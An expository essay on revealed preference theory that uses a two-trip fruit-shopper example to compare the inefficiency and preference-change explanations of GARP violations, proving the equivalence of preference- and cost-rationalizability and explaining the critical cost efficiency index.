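# Inefficient choice or changing preferences: two explanations of inconsistent choices

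## One record of purchases, two explanations

Revealed preference theory is a branch of economics in which researchers infer what people want from prices and purchases alone. When a person's purchases are consistent, one stable ranking of goods can account for all of them. Purchases are often inconsistent, and economists can explain this in two ways. On the inefficiency explanation, the person has stable preferences but spends more than needed to satisfy them. On the preference-change explanation, the person always made the best purchase available at the time, but their preferences changed between purchases.

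Crawford and Pless (2026), in *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, illustrate the two explanations with a pair of diagrams based on the same prices and purchases. One shows a consumer with ordinary preferences who failed to optimise, and the other shows a consumer who optimised perfectly but whose preferences changed between purchases. A few terms and a small example will help show how these explanations can both fit the same record.

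### What a purchase reveals

A bundle is a list of quantities, one for each good, that someone buys at one time. With apples and bananas as the only goods, (4, 2) means four kilos of apples and two of bananas. Prices go in the same order, so at prices (2, 1) apples cost 2 euros a kilo and bananas cost 1. A data set is a finite list of observations, each recording the prices a consumer faced and the bundle they bought. The budget here is the amount the consumer spent at that observation, and they could have bought any bundle that cost no more.

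A utility function is a numerical ranking of bundles in which a higher number means more preferred. The numbers need not measure anything in the consumer's mind. Hands recounts in *The Road to Rationalization* that the economists who introduced utility in the 1870s thought of it as felt pleasure, but the "ordinal revolution" of the 1930s and 1940s dropped that interpretation and kept only the ranking. A bundle with utility 8 is better than one with utility 4, but it is not twice as good in any sense that matters here.

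Suppose a consumer buys bundle X on a day when bundle Y would have cost no more. If the consumer was choosing well, X must be at least as good as Y. If Y was strictly cheaper, X must be strictly better, because the consumer could have bought Y and a little more fruit but still chose X.

The stronger conclusion depends on the assumption that more is better. Some such assumption is unavoidable. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that a consumer who was indifferent between all bundles could have bought anything, so no record of purchases could rule out such indifference.

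When someone buys a bundle X, economists say that X is revealed preferred to any bundle that cost no more at the same prices, and to any bundle that those are revealed preferred to. Someone might make a chain of purchases, buying X when Y cost no more, then Y when Z cost no more, and then Z when X was strictly cheaper. Even if no two of these purchases conflict directly, together they imply that X is at least as good as Y, Y is at least as good as Z, and Z is strictly better than X, so no ranking can satisfy all three conditions.

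The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out every circle of this kind, long or short. Under GARP, if X is revealed preferred to Y, the consumer never chose Y when X was strictly cheaper.

A consumer who always picks the best affordable bundle by one fixed ranking will satisfy GARP. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the less obvious converse. By Afriat's theorem, a finite data set fits one well-behaved utility function exactly when it satisfies GARP, where "well-behaved" means that more of any good raises utility and that small changes in a bundle never make utility jump. So a researcher can find out whether any such ranking exists by checking the record for circles, without guessing at the ranking's shape.

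Data that pass GARP are usually called "rationalizable", or in full "preference-rationalizable", meaning that one utility function ranks every chosen bundle at least as high as everything that cost no more. The longer name distinguishes this from cost-rationalizability, where one utility function makes every chosen bundle the cheapest way of reaching the utility it gives. Polisson and Quah (2024) show in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* that GARP is the test for both, so a record that fails one fails the other.

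### Two shopping trips

About the smallest record that can show inconsistent choices has two purchases. A shopper buys fruit on Monday and again on Friday, and the prices of apples and bananas swap in between.

| | Monday | Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Prices (apples, bananas) | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Bundle bought | (4, 2) | (2, 4) |
| Cost of that bundle | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of the other day's bundle | 8 | 8 |

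On Monday, apples cost 2 euros a kilo and bananas 1 euro, so four kilos of apples and two of bananas cost 8 + 2 = 10 euros. Friday's bundle, two kilos of apples and four of bananas, would have cost 4 + 4 = 8 euros at Monday's prices. On Friday, apples cost 1 euro a kilo and bananas 2 euros, so Friday's bundle cost 2 + 8 = 10 euros, and Monday's would have cost 4 + 4 = 8 euros.

On Monday the shopper bought (4, 2) although (2, 4) was 2 euros cheaper, which reveals a strict preference for (4, 2). On Friday the shopper bought (2, 4) although (4, 2) was 2 euros cheaper, which reveals the opposite preference. These choices violate GARP, so by Afriat's theorem no single well-behaved utility function fits the record.

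The choices conflict because the shopper bought more of whichever fruit was more expensive that day. If the shopper had instead bought (2, 4) on Monday and (4, 2) on Friday, there would be no conflict. Each purchase would have cost 8 euros and the other day's bundle would have cost 10, so neither bundle would be revealed preferred to the other.

**The preference-change explanation.** Economists often work with a Cobb-Douglas consumer, who spends a fixed share of the budget on each good whatever the prices. The utility of a kilos of apples and b kilos of bananas is a^s × b^(1−s), where s is a number between 0 and 1. At the best bundle, the last euro spent on apples must add as much utility as the last euro spent on bananas, because otherwise the shopper would gain by moving a euro from one to the other. The gain from one more euro on apples is proportional to s divided by the amount already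 spent on apples, and the gain for bananas is proportional to 1 − s divided by the amount already spent on bananas. The two gains are equal only when the shopper spends a share s of the budget on apples and 1 − s on bananas.

Now let s be 0.8 on Monday and 0.2 on Friday. On Monday the shopper spends 80% of the 10 euros, or 8 euros, on apples at 2 euros a kilo and the other 2 euros on bananas at 1 euro a kilo. That buys four kilos of apples and two kilos of bananas. On Friday the shopper spends 2 euros on apples at 1 euro a kilo and 8 euros on bananas at 2 euros a kilo, which buys two kilos of apples and four kilos of bananas. These are the bundles in the table.

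Each purchase was the best the shopper could afford, judged by that day's tastes. If Monday's tastes had lasted until Friday, the shopper would have spent 8 euros on apples at their new low price and bought (8, 1). The Cobb-Douglas form is only a convenience here. Many other pairs of utility functions would produce the same two purchases, since a single purchase reveals very little about the preferences behind it.

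In the inefficiency explanation, the shopper has the same utility function on both days, U = min(2a + b, a + 2b), which is the smaller of the two sums. A bundle costs 2a + b at Monday's prices and a + 2b at Friday's, so its utility is its cost on whichever day it is cheaper.

The two sums are 10 and 8 for (4, 2), and 8 and 10 for (2, 4). Both bundles therefore have a utility of 8, and the shopper likes them equally. On Monday the shopper paid 10 euros, but could have reached the same utility by buying (2, 4) for 8 euros. No cheaper bundle would have been enough, because Monday's bill is 2a + b and utility can never exceed 2a + b. On Friday the shopper again paid 10 euros, although (4, 2) would have given the same utility for 8 euros.

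The result also doesn't depend on using an odd-looking function. A Cobb-Douglas consumer who always splits the budget evenly between the two fruits likes (4, 2) and (2, 4) equally too. At Monday's prices, the cheapest bundle this consumer likes as much as Monday's purchase is again (2, 4), which costs 8 euros.

### How much was lost

Under the preference-change explanation the shopper lost nothing, whereas under the inefficiency explanation, with the function above, 2 euros in every 10 bought no extra utility. Crawford and Pless are explicit that by poor decisions they mean failures to follow one's own preferences, which waste money, rather than purchases a well-informed official would disapprove of.

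The difference between the two explanations matters when someone tries to help the shopper. Suppose a friend does the shopping, brings home (2, 4) on Monday and (4, 2) on Friday, and hands back 2 euros each time. If the shopper's utility is min(2a + b, a + 2b), the shopper is as well off in fruit as before and has 4 euros more.

If the shopper really has the two sets of Cobb-Douglas tastes, the friend has done harm. By Monday's tastes, the bundle (2, 4) is only as good as about 6.60 euros spent well at Monday's prices. The friend has saved the shopper 2 euros but lost them about 3.40 euros' worth of fruit, and the same happens on Friday. The same record therefore supports two opposite pieces of advice, and we cannot tell from the table which is right.

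An observer can conclude a little more by assuming that preferences were stable. If (2, 4) ranks at least as high as (4, 2), the shopper overpaid by at least 2 euros on Monday, when (2, 4) was on offer for 8. Otherwise, the shopper overpaid by at least 2 euros on Friday. So under any stable, complete ranking, the shopper wasted at least a fifth of the budget on at least one trip. This figure comes directly from the prices and quantities, and Afriat later built a widely used efficiency index on figures of this kind.

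How much more than a fifth is wasted, and on which day, depends on the preference ranking. If the shopper's tastes stay fixed at Monday's 80%, Monday's purchase is fully efficient but Friday's is very inefficient, since about 4.35 euros would have bought as much utility on Friday as the shopper got for 10.

Crawford and Pless see a considerable practical advantage in describing a GARP violation as cost inefficiency, because a researcher can do so using only observables. Describing it as a change in preferences requires some knowledge of the preferences, which nobody observes. The same was true of the calculations above, where finding the 20% required no utility function, but finding the swing from an 80% share to a 20% share required the Cobb-Douglas form.

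But this advantage in measurement does not make inefficiency the more likely explanation. The 20% is a loss only if the shopper wanted the same things on both days, which is as hard to observe as anything the changing-preferences explanation assumes. Strictly, 20% is the smallest amount of waste consistent with stable preferences.

### Consistency and constancy

Revealed preference theory has assumed stable preferences since Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1938. Samuelson hoped to free the theory of consumer behaviour "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept", a phrase that Alan Isaac quotes in lecture notes of 2008. He replaced utility with a consistency requirement, now called the weak axiom, which says that a competitive consumer never reveals each of two bundles to be preferred to the other. Hendrik Houthakker extended the idea from pairs to chains in 1950. Because people make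 their purchases at different times, requiring consistent behaviour also requires preferences to stay the same between purchases.

Murray Rothbard, an economist of the Austrian school, attacked Samuelson on this point in 1956. In *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, he argues that revealed preference theorists confused consistency with constancy. Consistency means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C at a given moment also prefers A to C, while constancy means keeping the same ranking over time. Rothbard allows that a lapse in consistency might deserve to be called irrational, but he sees nothing irrational in changing one's mind.

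The fruit shopper example supports Rothbard's point. Each of the two Cobb-Douglas rankings is consistent, yet the purchases violate GARP. Rothbard then concludes that no valid theory can assume constant preferences, which seems too strong. A researcher can treat constancy as a hypothesis and look for purchases that contradict it. But GARP tests constancy and efficient choice together, so a violation does not show which of the two failed.

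The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences gives several reasons to think that preferences change. Eating varies with blood sugar, and many other patterns of behaviour change with age. Economists have had some success explaining behaviour by habit formation and by imitation of other people. Most adults can also remember liking things they no longer like. Given this evidence, it would be strange to treat preference change as a last-resort explanation, particularly for something like fruit, where a shopper may have had enough apples by Friday.

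George Stigler and Gary Becker made the opposing case in 1977, arguing that addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of marketing are all compatible with stable preferences. In their account, people's information, incomes or the prices they face change, but their tastes stay the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists largely stopped discussing preference change as a result, though according to the same entry, it is doubtful that changes in information can account for every case.

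Even if Stigler and Becker are right, the fruit shopper need not have chosen inefficiently. Suppose the shopper bit into one of Monday's apples on Tuesday and found it mealy. The shopper's deeper tastes, such as a liking for crisp fruit, are the same on Friday as on Monday, but the shopper now ranks bundles of apples and bananas differently, and Friday's purchase wasted nothing. An observer who has only the prices and quantities cannot distinguish this from a change of taste. Both cases belong under the preference-change explanation because the shopper's utility function over bundles was not the same on both days.

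Changes of this sort can also go undetected. Isaac lists a known weakness of revealed preference tests: they test nothing when budgets do not overlap, for example when spending grows much faster than prices change. If the shopper has 20 euros on Friday instead of 10, and tastes still swing from 80% on apples to 20%, the Friday bundle becomes (4, 8). At Monday's prices that bundle would have cost 16 euros, well beyond the 10 the shopper spent, so Monday's purchase does not reveal how the two bundles compare. Only Friday's purchase ranks them, so there is no circle and GARP holds. One well-behaved utility function fits both trips, although the shopper's tastes changed as much as before.

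## Two definitions of rational choice and why they coincide

A record of purchases is preference-rationalizable if there is a single utility function under which the shopper always got as much utility as the money could buy. It is cost-rationalizable if there is a single utility function under which the shopper never paid more than necessary for the utility they got. The two definitions are equivalent for almost any utility function an economist would write down. Polisson and Quah worked out the conditions for this equivalence, and their proofs are short enough to follow step by step.

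### The definitions

Write p_t for the prices at observation t and x_t for the bundle the consumer bought. Another bundle y would have cost p_t·y, which is each price times the quantity, added up. A utility function U preference-rationalizes a data set if, at every observation t,

U(x_t) ≥ U(y) for every bundle y with p_t·y ≤ p_t·x_t.

It cost-rationalizes the data set if, at every observation t,

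p_t·x_t ≤ p_t·y for every bundle y with U(y) ≥ U(x_t).

Both definitions use a single function U for all the observations, and they differ only in how they treat ties. Suppose there was an alternative to the purchase that looks like an improvement:

| The alternative was | Preference-rationalizability | Cost-rationalizability |
|---|---|---|
| better and cheaper | rules it out | rules it out |
| better, at the same cost | rules it out | allows it |
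| equally good and cheaper | allows it | rules it out |

Real data rarely satisfy either definition exactly, so Polisson and Quah also define weaker versions. They give each observation an efficiency coefficient e_t, which is above 0 and at most 1. U e-rationalizes the data if x_t is at least as good as every bundle that cost no more than e_t times what the consumer spent. U e-cost-rationalizes the data if every bundle at least as good as x_t cost at least e_t times what the consumer spent. When all the coefficients are 1, these are the original definitions.

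The fruit shopper meets both weaker standards with a coefficient of 0.8 on each day. The function min(2a + b, a + 2b) gives each 10-euro purchase a utility of 8. On either day, a utility of 8 cost at least 8 euros, and 8 euros could not have bought a higher utility.

### From one definition to the other

Suppose that U preference-rationalizes the data. To show that U also cost-rationalizes them, Polisson and Quah assume local nonsatiation, which means that arbitrarily close to any bundle there is a strictly better one. If U did not cost-rationalize the data, then at some observation t there would be a bundle y that was at least as good as x_t and strictly cheaper. Every bundle close enough to y would also be cheaper than x_t. By local nonsatiation, one of these bundles would be strictly better than y, and therefore strictly better than x_t. The consumer could have afforded it, which contradicts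 the assumption that U preference-rationalizes the data.

Going the other way takes continuity, the assumption that small changes in a bundle never make utility jump. Suppose that U cost-rationalizes the data, but that some bundle y was strictly better than x_t and cost no more. Remove a little of everything from y. The trimmed bundle costs strictly less than x_t, and if the cut is small enough, continuity keeps it better than x_t. So x_t was not the cheapest way of reaching its own utility, which contradicts cost-rationalizability. (If y is the empty basket there is nothing to trim, but an empty basket is already cheaper than x_t, since the consumer spent something.)

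Both arguments go through with efficiency coefficients. One only has to replace the cost of x_t by e_t times that cost.

*Consumer Choice 2*, a set of lecture slides by Dean, explains the two assumptions, local nonsatiation and continuity, with a story from the economist Ariel Rubinstein. The furthest a turtle can travel in a day is one kilometre, and the shortest time in which it can travel one kilometre is a day. Either statement can be true without the other, although they sound equivalent. A turtle that covers the kilometre by noon and sleeps until midnight travels at most one kilometre in a day, but needs only half a day to do so. A turtle that creeps towards the one-kilometre mark all day, then jumps to two kilometres at midnight, needs a full day to cover one kilometre but travels two in that day. If time stands for money and distance for utility, local nonsatiation rules out the first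 case and continuity rules out the second.

### The same pair of problems in the textbooks

Economics students learn this pair of ideas early, in a setting where the utility function is known. *Consumer Theory* (Levin and Milgrom, 2004) sets out the consumer problem, in which the consumer looks for the best bundle that costs no more than a budget w. In the expenditure minimisation problem, the consumer looks for the cheapest bundle that reaches a given level of utility. The solution to the consumer problem is called Marshallian demand, and the solution to the expenditure minimisation problem is called Hicksian demand.

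A standard theorem connects the two definitions. *The Expenditure Minimization Problem*, a set of study notes, gives its exact conditions. Suppose utility is continuous and locally nonsatiated and all prices are positive. Then the best bundle for someone with w > 0 to spend is also the cheapest way of reaching the utility it gives, and it costs exactly w. Conversely, if a utility target is higher than the utility of having nothing, the cheapest bundle that reaches it is also the best bundle for someone who has exactly that bundle's cost to spend, and it gives exactly the target utility. For example, (2, 4) was the cheapest bundle that the evenly splitting Cobb-Douglas consumer liked as much as Monday's purchase, and it is also what this consumer buys with 8 euros at Monday's prices.

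Levin and Milgrom introduce the expenditure problem mainly because it is useful for separating two effects of a price change. When apples get cheaper, the shopper has a reason to switch from bananas to apples, and is also a little richer. The expenditure problem holds utility fixed, so it shows only the switching.

In textbook theory, an economist starts from the utility function and works out what the consumer buys at every price. In revealed preference theory, the economist knows only a few purchases, not the utility function. The utility target is then the utility that the actual purchase gave, which nobody observes. The economist can therefore only ask whether some utility function makes every purchase optimal.

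### One test for both

Economists allow for inefficiency by using a weakened form of GARP called e-GARP. At observation t, the chosen bundle x_t counts as revealed preferred to another chosen bundle x_s only if x_s would have cost no more than e_t times what the consumer spent, and as strictly preferred only if x_s would have cost less than that. As with ordinary GARP, the choices violate e-GARP if these comparisons form a cycle with at least one strict preference.

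With a coefficient of 0.9, the fruit shopper's budget shrinks from 10 euros to 9 on each day. The other day's bundle cost 8 euros, so each bundle is strictly preferred to the other, and the record fails. With a coefficient of 0.8, the budget shrinks to 8 euros, exactly the cost of the other bundle. Each bundle is then only weakly preferred to the other, so the record passes. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that lowering the coefficients can only remove comparisons, so a record that passes at one level also passes at every lower level. A record's CCEI is roughly the highest common coefficient at which it passes.

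Polisson and Quah's main theorem is that a data set satisfies e-GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function e-rationalizes it. The version with a common coefficient goes back to a 1973 paper by Afriat. The same data sets can be e-rationalized if the utility function is only required to be locally nonsatiated.

Such a function guarantees e-GARP for the same reason that one fixed ranking guarantees GARP. A circle starts and ends at the same bundle, so utility cannot fall at any link.

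The harder direction is to start from a record that satisfies e-GARP and build the function. The absence of bad circles guarantees that one can find, for each observation t, a number φ_t and a positive number λ_t such that, for every pair of observations s and t,

φ_s ≤ φ_t + λ_t × (p_t·x_s − e_t p_t·x_t).

One can think of φ_t as a provisional utility level for observation t and of λ_t as the value of an extra euro there. Now define the utility of any bundle y as the smallest, over all observations t, of

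φ_t + λ_t × (p_t·y − e_t p_t·x_t).

Each of these expressions is continuous and increases with the quantities in y, so the smallest of them does too. The inequalities ensure that U(x_t) is at least φ_t. If y cost no more than e_t times the spending at observation t, the bracket for that observation is zero or negative, so U(y) is at most φ_t. So x_t is at least as good as y, as e-rationalizability requires.

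For the fruit shopper at 0.8, the inequalities hold with φ = 8 and λ = 1 on both days. Monday's expression becomes 8 + (2a + b) − 8, or 2a + b, and Friday's becomes a + 2b. The recipe therefore gives min(2a + b, a + 2b), the function used for the shopper above.

Because this function is well behaved, it also e-cost-rationalizes the data. Polisson and Quah complete the equivalence by showing that any record that a continuous function e-cost-rationalizes must satisfy e-GARP. Their proof uses both definitions because GARP needs both weak and strict rankings. Preference-rationalizability implies that x_t is at least as good as x_s if x_s would have cost no more than x_t, and cost-rationalizability implies that x_t is strictly better if x_s would have cost less.

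So the definitions agree in two respects. A continuous, locally nonsatiated utility function that satisfies one definition also satisfies the other. And if economists consider only well-behaved functions, exactly the same records of choices pass under both definitions. Economists have therefore come to mix the terms of the two definitions. For example, *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) calls the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) the "rationalizability score".

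### What happens without the conditions

A constant utility function preference-rationalizes any record, since it makes the consumer indifferent between all bundles. But it cost-rationalizes no record, because an empty basket would have been just as good and would have cost nothing. Adding an efficiency coefficient does not change this, since any positive share of the consumer's spending is still more than zero.

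A utility function can also cost-rationalize a purchase without preference-rationalizing it. Suppose a consumer makes a single purchase of one unit of each of two goods at prices (1, 1). Let utility be the total quantity of the two goods, except that (2, 0) has a utility of 3 instead of 2. The purchase (1, 1) has a utility of 2, and no bundle with a utility of 2 or more costs less than 2 euros, so the function cost-rationalizes the purchase. But (2, 0) also costs 2 euros and has a higher utility, so the function does not preference-rationalize it. This happens because utility jumps at (2, 0), so reducing that bundle by any amount loses the extra utility.

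In this example the failure is in the function. The single purchase is consistent, and utility equal to total quantity would fit it under both definitions. The same jump can make GARP the wrong test. Suppose the consumer later buys (2, 0) at prices (6, 5), paying 12 euros when (1, 1) would have cost 11. The earlier purchase revealed (1, 1) to be at least as good as (2, 0), so the two purchases violate GARP. But the function with the jump cost-rationalizes both, because any other bundle with a utility of 3 would have cost at least 15 euros at the later prices.

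Similar trouble arises in a case that may seem less artificial, when goods come only in whole units. In an example adapted from Dziewulski and colleagues, a shopper buys one pack of paper towels when towels cost 3 euros and soap costs 2, and one bar of soap when the prices are reversed. If utility is the number of items, the shopper did as well as possible both times, because 3 euros could never buy more than one item. But the shopper could have bought one item for 2 euros each time, so the purchases were not cost-efficient, and they violate GARP.

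Polisson and Quah (2012), in *Revealed Preference in a Discrete Consumption Space*, give an example of the reverse. Their shopper gets a utility of 3 from one unit of good A or two units of good B, and 2 from one unit of B. The shopper buys one A when A costs 1 and B costs a half, and one B when both cost 1. In each case, no cheaper purchase would have given as much utility. But when the shopper bought B, one A would have cost the same and given more utility, and the record again violates GARP. When goods come only in whole units, a consumer has to meet both standards to be sure of satisfying GARP.

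### Explaining any record at all

These results concern two definitions that both assume one stable utility function. They are easy to confuse with the claim that any inconsistent record of choices can be attributed either to inefficiency or to changing preferences. That claim is also true, but for much simpler reasons.

Changing preferences can explain a record of purchases if the consumer has a new utility function, U_t(y) = p_t·y, at every observation. The consumer then values each bundle at what it cost that day. Any bundle that cost the same as the purchase or less has no higher utility, so every purchase was optimal. For the fruit shopper, utility is 2a + b on Monday and a + 2b on Friday. With these functions, the shopper is indifferent between all the ways of spending 10 euros. The Cobb-Douglas tastes with shares of 80% and 20% would instead make each purchase the single best choice.

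Inefficiency can explain the record with a single utility function if the efficiency coefficient is low enough. For each pair of observations s and t, the cost of x_s at the prices of observation t is some fraction of what the consumer spent at t. Let e be the smallest of these fractions, including the case s = t, where the fraction is 1. Because all prices are positive and no purchase was empty, e is above zero. Now let the utility of a bundle y be the smallest value of p_t·y divided by p_t·x_t over all observations t. Every purchase then has a utility of at least e, and any bundle that cost no more than e times the spending at some observation has a utility of at most e. This function therefore e-rationalizes the whole record, and because it is well behaved, it also e-cost-rationalizes the record.

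For the fruit shopper, the smallest fraction is 0.8, and the function is min(2a + b, a + 2b) divided by 10. Both explanations use the same two sums. An economist who favours changing preferences uses a different sum each day, while one who favours inefficiency uses the smaller of the two each day.

Since either explanation can fit any record of choices, neither is informative until someone limits how much waste or preference change it allows. If an economist allows at most 10% waste on any trip, stable preferences cannot account for the fruit shopper's choices, but with an allowance of 20% they can. Similarly, if tastes are Cobb-Douglas and the share spent on apples may move by at most 10 percentage points, changing preferences cannot account for the choices, because that would require a swing of 60 points.

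It is harder to set such a limit without choosing a form for the utility function. Echenique (2021), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, notes that sufficiently unstable preferences fit any data trivially, and outlines a way to measure how unstable preferences must be to explain a record of purchases. The economist finds a utility function for each purchase that makes it optimal, choosing the functions to be as similar as possible. If one function makes every purchase optimal, the distance between the functions is zero. The constraints are linear inequalities, so the calculation is manageable. But utility numbers express only a ranking, and halving all of them would halve Echenique's distance without changing any preference. An economist would have to fix a scale before the distance meant anything. An efficiency coefficient does not have this problem because it is a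 share of spending.

### What a failure can show

Crawford and Pless present two diagrams of the same inconsistent purchases and attach one definition to each. In one, the consumer has stable preferences but optimises badly, which they describe as not cost-rationalizable. In the other, the consumer optimises perfectly but their preferences change, which they describe as not preference-rationalizable. Citing Polisson and Quah, they add that GARP characterises both definitions.

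We therefore cannot use these labels to distinguish the two consumers. If the fruit shopper had Cobb-Douglas tastes that swung from apples to bananas, the shopper wasted nothing, yet the purchases are not cost-rationalizable because no single function makes both of them cheapest. If the shopper instead had the preferences min(2a + b, a + 2b) and overpaid twice, the purchases are not preference-rationalizable, even though the shopper's preferences never changed.

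Both definitions, like GARP, assume that a person has a stable utility function and maximises it exactly. When choices violate GARP, an economist using either definition has to decide which assumption to give up.

Departures from cost-rationalizability can be measured using only prices and quantities, which Crawford and Pless see as a practical advantage. Departures from preference-rationalizability can be measured in the same way. Polisson and Quah define the CCEI in terms of preference-rationalizability and then show that the cost version gives the same number. The advantage therefore comes from assuming stable preferences, which both definitions do.

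### Why economists keep both definitions

Although the two definitions have the same test, they suit different situations. Preference-rationalizability takes the budget as given, which fits laboratory experiments where subjects receive money they can spend only on the goods offered. It fits grocery records less well. Deb, Kitamura and colleagues (2018) remark in *Revealed Price Preference* that it would be odd to assume people arrive at a supermarket with a budget already fixed, since what they spend depends on the prices they find.

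Polisson and Quah argue that cost-rationalizability is a reasonable standard for such partial records. A shopper has good reason not to overpay for food, whatever the total bill, because any money saved can go on something the researcher does not see. Polisson and Quah's 2012 paper proves this for a shopper whose overall utility depends on the groceries only through a utility function for groceries, and also rises with some other good that they can buy in any amount, such as petrol. If the shopper bought one basket of groceries when another was cheaper and at least as good, they could have bought the cheaper basket and a little more petrol. So a shopper who maximises overall utility never overpays for groceries. This also removes the difficulty with whole units. The shopper who paid 3 euros for towels when soap was just as good and cost 2 had nothing else to spend the spare euro on. If petrol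 had been for sale, they would have bought the soap.

The argument assumes that the shopper ranks baskets of groceries the same way regardless of what else they buy, which economists call weak separability. As Deb and colleagues explain, any test of GARP on part of a person's spending needs this assumption. If it holds, the test still works when an inheritance or a rise in rent changes how much the shopper spends on groceries, because their ranking of baskets stays the same. But the assumption can easily fail. Someone who buys a coffee machine may start to prefer coffee to tea, and if the researcher sees only groceries, their recorded choices may violate GARP. As with the mealy apple, the shopper has wasted nothing. The preference-change explanation applies because their ranking of grocery baskets has changed.

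Deb and colleagues also develop a separate model in which a consumer weighs the goods against the money they cost, so that the amount spent is part of the choice. In their example, a shopper buys three units of fresh produce and one pizza when each costs 1, and later buys one unit of produce and four pizzas when produce costs 2 and pizza still costs 1. Neither basket is revealed preferred to the other, because on each trip the other basket would have cost more than the shopper spent. But the later basket cost 6 and would have cost 5 at the earlier prices, so in their model the shopper was better off with the earlier prices. A GARP test on the two baskets does not rank the two sets of prices, because it takes the amount spent on each trip as given.

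For the same reason, cost-rationalizability doesn't restrict when a consumer aims for high utility and when they settle for less. Polisson and Quah illustrate this with a consumer who buys (1, 1) at prices (1, 1) and (2, 2) at prices (2, 2). The purchases cost 2 and 8, or 10 in total. Buying the large bundle at the low prices and the small one at the high prices would have cost only 8. The purchases still satisfy GARP and are cost-rationalizable, because each bundle was the cheapest way to reach its own utility at the prices the consumer faced. Polisson and Quah suggest that the expensive purchase might be food for a festive period. People want to eat well at a feast even if prices are high, and it would make little sense to call that a mistake. Crawford and Pless retell the example with a Thanksgiving turkey.

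Crawford and Pless extend the point to household supplies. They argue that someone who buys paper towels one day and soap another is aiming at different levels of utility, so there is no need to model the supplies the household already has. This seems too generous, because the freedom to choose a utility level covers changes in how much the consumer wants on a given day, but not changes in which good they want more. A household that runs out of towels on Monday and soap on Friday may well buy towels at 3 euros when soap costs 2, and then soap at 3 euros when towels cost 2. These are the purchases from the whole-unit example, and they violate GARP whatever levels of utility the household was aiming for.

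## Firms with measured output, consumers without it

Economists learned to measure cost inefficiency in firms before they applied the idea to shoppers. Firms are easier to assess because an observer can measure what they produce. Suppose a smoothie company makes the same two purchases as the shopper, at the same prices. It buys (4, 2) on Monday and (2, 4) on Friday, and makes 8 litres each time. On Monday it could have made 8 litres with Friday's recipe, using two kilos of apples and four of bananas, for 8 euros instead of 10. A fifth of Monday's spending was therefore unnecessary. On Friday the company could have saved the same amount by using Monday's recipe.

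### Testing a firm

In 1972 Afriat, and separately Giora Hanoch and Michael Rothschild, showed how to test firms in this way without assuming any formula relating inputs to output. Varian (1984), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Production Analysis*, used such tests to estimate a firm's technology and forecast its behavior in new situations.

Write p_t for the prices of the inputs at observation t, x_t for the inputs the firm used, and q_t for its output. A firm that minimises its costs must satisfy

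p_t·x_t ≤ p_t·x_s whenever q_s ≥ q_t.

Under this condition, the firm never pays more for a batch than it would have paid for the inputs of any other batch at least as large. The condition is also sufficient, because for any record that satisfies it, an economist can construct a technology for which every choice of inputs was the cheapest.

In *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models*, Varian (1990) argues that hardly any firm minimises its costs exactly, so how far a firm falls short is more interesting than whether it does. He measures this by the share of its costs that the firm could have saved, which is 1 − p_t·x_s / p_t·x_t. For the smoothie company, this is 1 − 8/10, or 20%, on both days.

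Now suppose the company made 8 litres on Monday but only 6 on Friday. Nobody has seen Friday's recipe produce 8 litres, so there is no evidence that Monday's purchase was wasteful. But on Friday the company could have used Monday's recipe to make more than the 6 litres it needed, for 8 euros instead of 10. The outputs therefore show that all the known waste was on Friday. If they were reversed, it would all be on Monday.

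The comparison assumes that the company could have used either recipe on either day. Varian notes, in discussing profits, that if a firm's better choices nearly always come later in the record, the firm may have been learning or its technology may have improved, so the better choices may not have been available earlier. For firms, the equivalent of the preference-change explanation is that every choice was efficient and the technology changed. We can check this explanation against measured output. If the same inputs yield 6 litres in March and 8 litres in June, the technology has changed. When a shopper buys the same basket in March and June, we have no measurements of utility to compare.

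### From litres to utility

Echenique quotes Afriat's 1972 remark that the output of consumption is "without a specific magnitude and hence also without a price". An observer cannot measure directly whether Monday's fruit gave the shopper more utility than Friday's, and has to infer the ranking from the purchases. This is why GARP, unlike the firm's test, involves chains of comparisons.

In 1973 Afriat extended the measurement of inefficiency to consumers. An economist can work out a firm's efficiency from its output, but a consumer has no measured output, so Afriat's method starts from a level of efficiency and checks whether any stable ranking of bundles is compatible with the consumer's choices at that level. The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) is the highest compatible level, or more exactly the supremum of the common efficiency coefficients e at which the data satisfy e-GARP, the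 weakened form of GARP.

The fruit shopper's CCEI is 0.8, the ratio of the alternative's cost (8 euros) to the amount spent (10 euros) on both days.

The two ratios are usually different. Echenique gives an example in which a consumer spends 1 on each of two occasions. The second bundle would have cost 0.5 on the first occasion, and the first bundle would have cost 0.8 on the second. The circle needs both comparisons, so it breaks as soon as one fails, which happens just below 0.8. The CCEI is again 0.8, and the 0.5 does not affect it. In longer records, every circle likewise breaks at or just below the largest ratio among its links, and the CCEI is the smallest of these breaking points across all the circles in the record.

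The economist can find it by binary search, without listing the circles, because a record that passes at one level of efficiency also passes at every lower level. The first trial is e = 1, and if the record fails, the next is a half. Each later trial is halfway between the highest known pass and the lowest known failure. The fruit shopper fails at 1, and the search then goes as follows.

| e | Reduced budget (euros) | Result | The CCEI lies between |
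|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.00 | pass | 0.5 and 1 |
| 0.75 | 7.50 | pass | 0.75 and 1 |
| 0.875 | 8.75 | fail | 0.75 and 0.875 |
| 0.8125 | 8.13 | fail | 0.75 and 0.8125 |
| 0.78125 | 7.81 | pass | 0.78125 and 0.8125 |

Each trial halves the remaining gap, so ten trials locate the index to within a thousandth. A trial is quick because Warshall's algorithm, a standard routine, traces all the chains of comparisons in a record.

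### Why nobody needs to know the utility function

The definition of the CCEI involves every well-behaved utility function, and an economist could never test them all. The theorem on e-GARP makes this unnecessary, because some well-behaved function fits at efficiency e exactly when the costs contain no bad circle at that level. For the fruit shopper, the calculation uses four numbers, the cost of each bundle on each day: 10, 8, 8 and 10. For a hundred purchases, it uses ten thousand costs, all calculated from prices and quantities.

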